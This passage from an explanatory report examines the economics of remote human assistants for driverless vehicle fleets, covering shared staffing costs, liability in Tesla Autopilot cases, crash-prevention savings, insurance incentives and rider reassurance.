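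Small fleets could share these people, as they could share remote assistants. Suppose 100 companies with 20 robots each use the same service, and each robot prompts one five-minute call a month. With two people on duty around the clock, only about one caller in 40 would have to wait. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier, this would cost about $260 a year per robot, compared with $13,000 if each company staffed its own desk. The companies would have to let the service stop and move their robots.

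### What companies and insurers stand to gain

A remote person could reduce a company's legal costs by preventing crashes or by taking some of the blame for them. Court cases about driver assistance show how blame can shift to a person. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court considered whether Tesla should face punitive damages, which are added to a victim's compensation to punish the defendant. The court gave Tesla credit for having "repeatedly warned" drivers, according to MTLR's *Driving Uncertainty*.

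Keeping a person in the loop doesn't reliably protect a company from liability. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, but still awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

A robotaxi company would usually gain less from blaming a remote assistant than a carmaker gains from blaming a driver. A Tesla owner is a customer, so Tesla avoids whatever share of the blame falls on the owner. A remote assistant works for the robotaxi company or its contractor, so the company may have to pay for the assistant's mistake anyway. Shifting the blame would save the company money mainly if a contractor employed the assistant, especially a contractor abroad that victims would find hard to sue.

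Preventing crashes is a sounder financial reason to keep remote staff. Keeping 70 assistants on duty all year costs about $18 million at $30 an hour. Assuming a serious injury claim costs $5 million on average, the centre would pay for itself by preventing about four more such claims a year than its mistakes caused. Getting stuck cars moving would add to that value.

Insurers could encourage companies to keep remote assistants if the claims data supported it. Greenberg Traurig reports that some insurers already work with driverless-car companies to price risk by how the vehicles are used. With enough data, an insurer could charge a fleet less if its assistants prevented crashes and more if their mistakes caused them. States also require companies to carry insurance, including more than $5 million for driverless testing in California, Nevada and Arizona, but these minimums don't show whether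 insurers value remote assistants.

Insurance can also change how much care courts expect from drivers. Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that courts raised the standard of care for human drivers after governments made motor insurance compulsory in the twentieth century. If courts did the same for computer drivers, companies would gain more from preventing crashes. They would keep remote assistants as long as those assistants prevented more harm than the same money spent on better software would.

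The value of reassuring riders is harder to measure. If a survey asked people whether they wanted a human available, most would probably say yes, because the answer wouldn't commit them to paying for one. A company could learn more by offering some riders a slightly cheaper trip without a person on call, with other safety measures in place, and counting how many accepted. Even if most refused, a help line that passengers seldom used would need far fewer staff than a centre that handles cars' requests for help all day.
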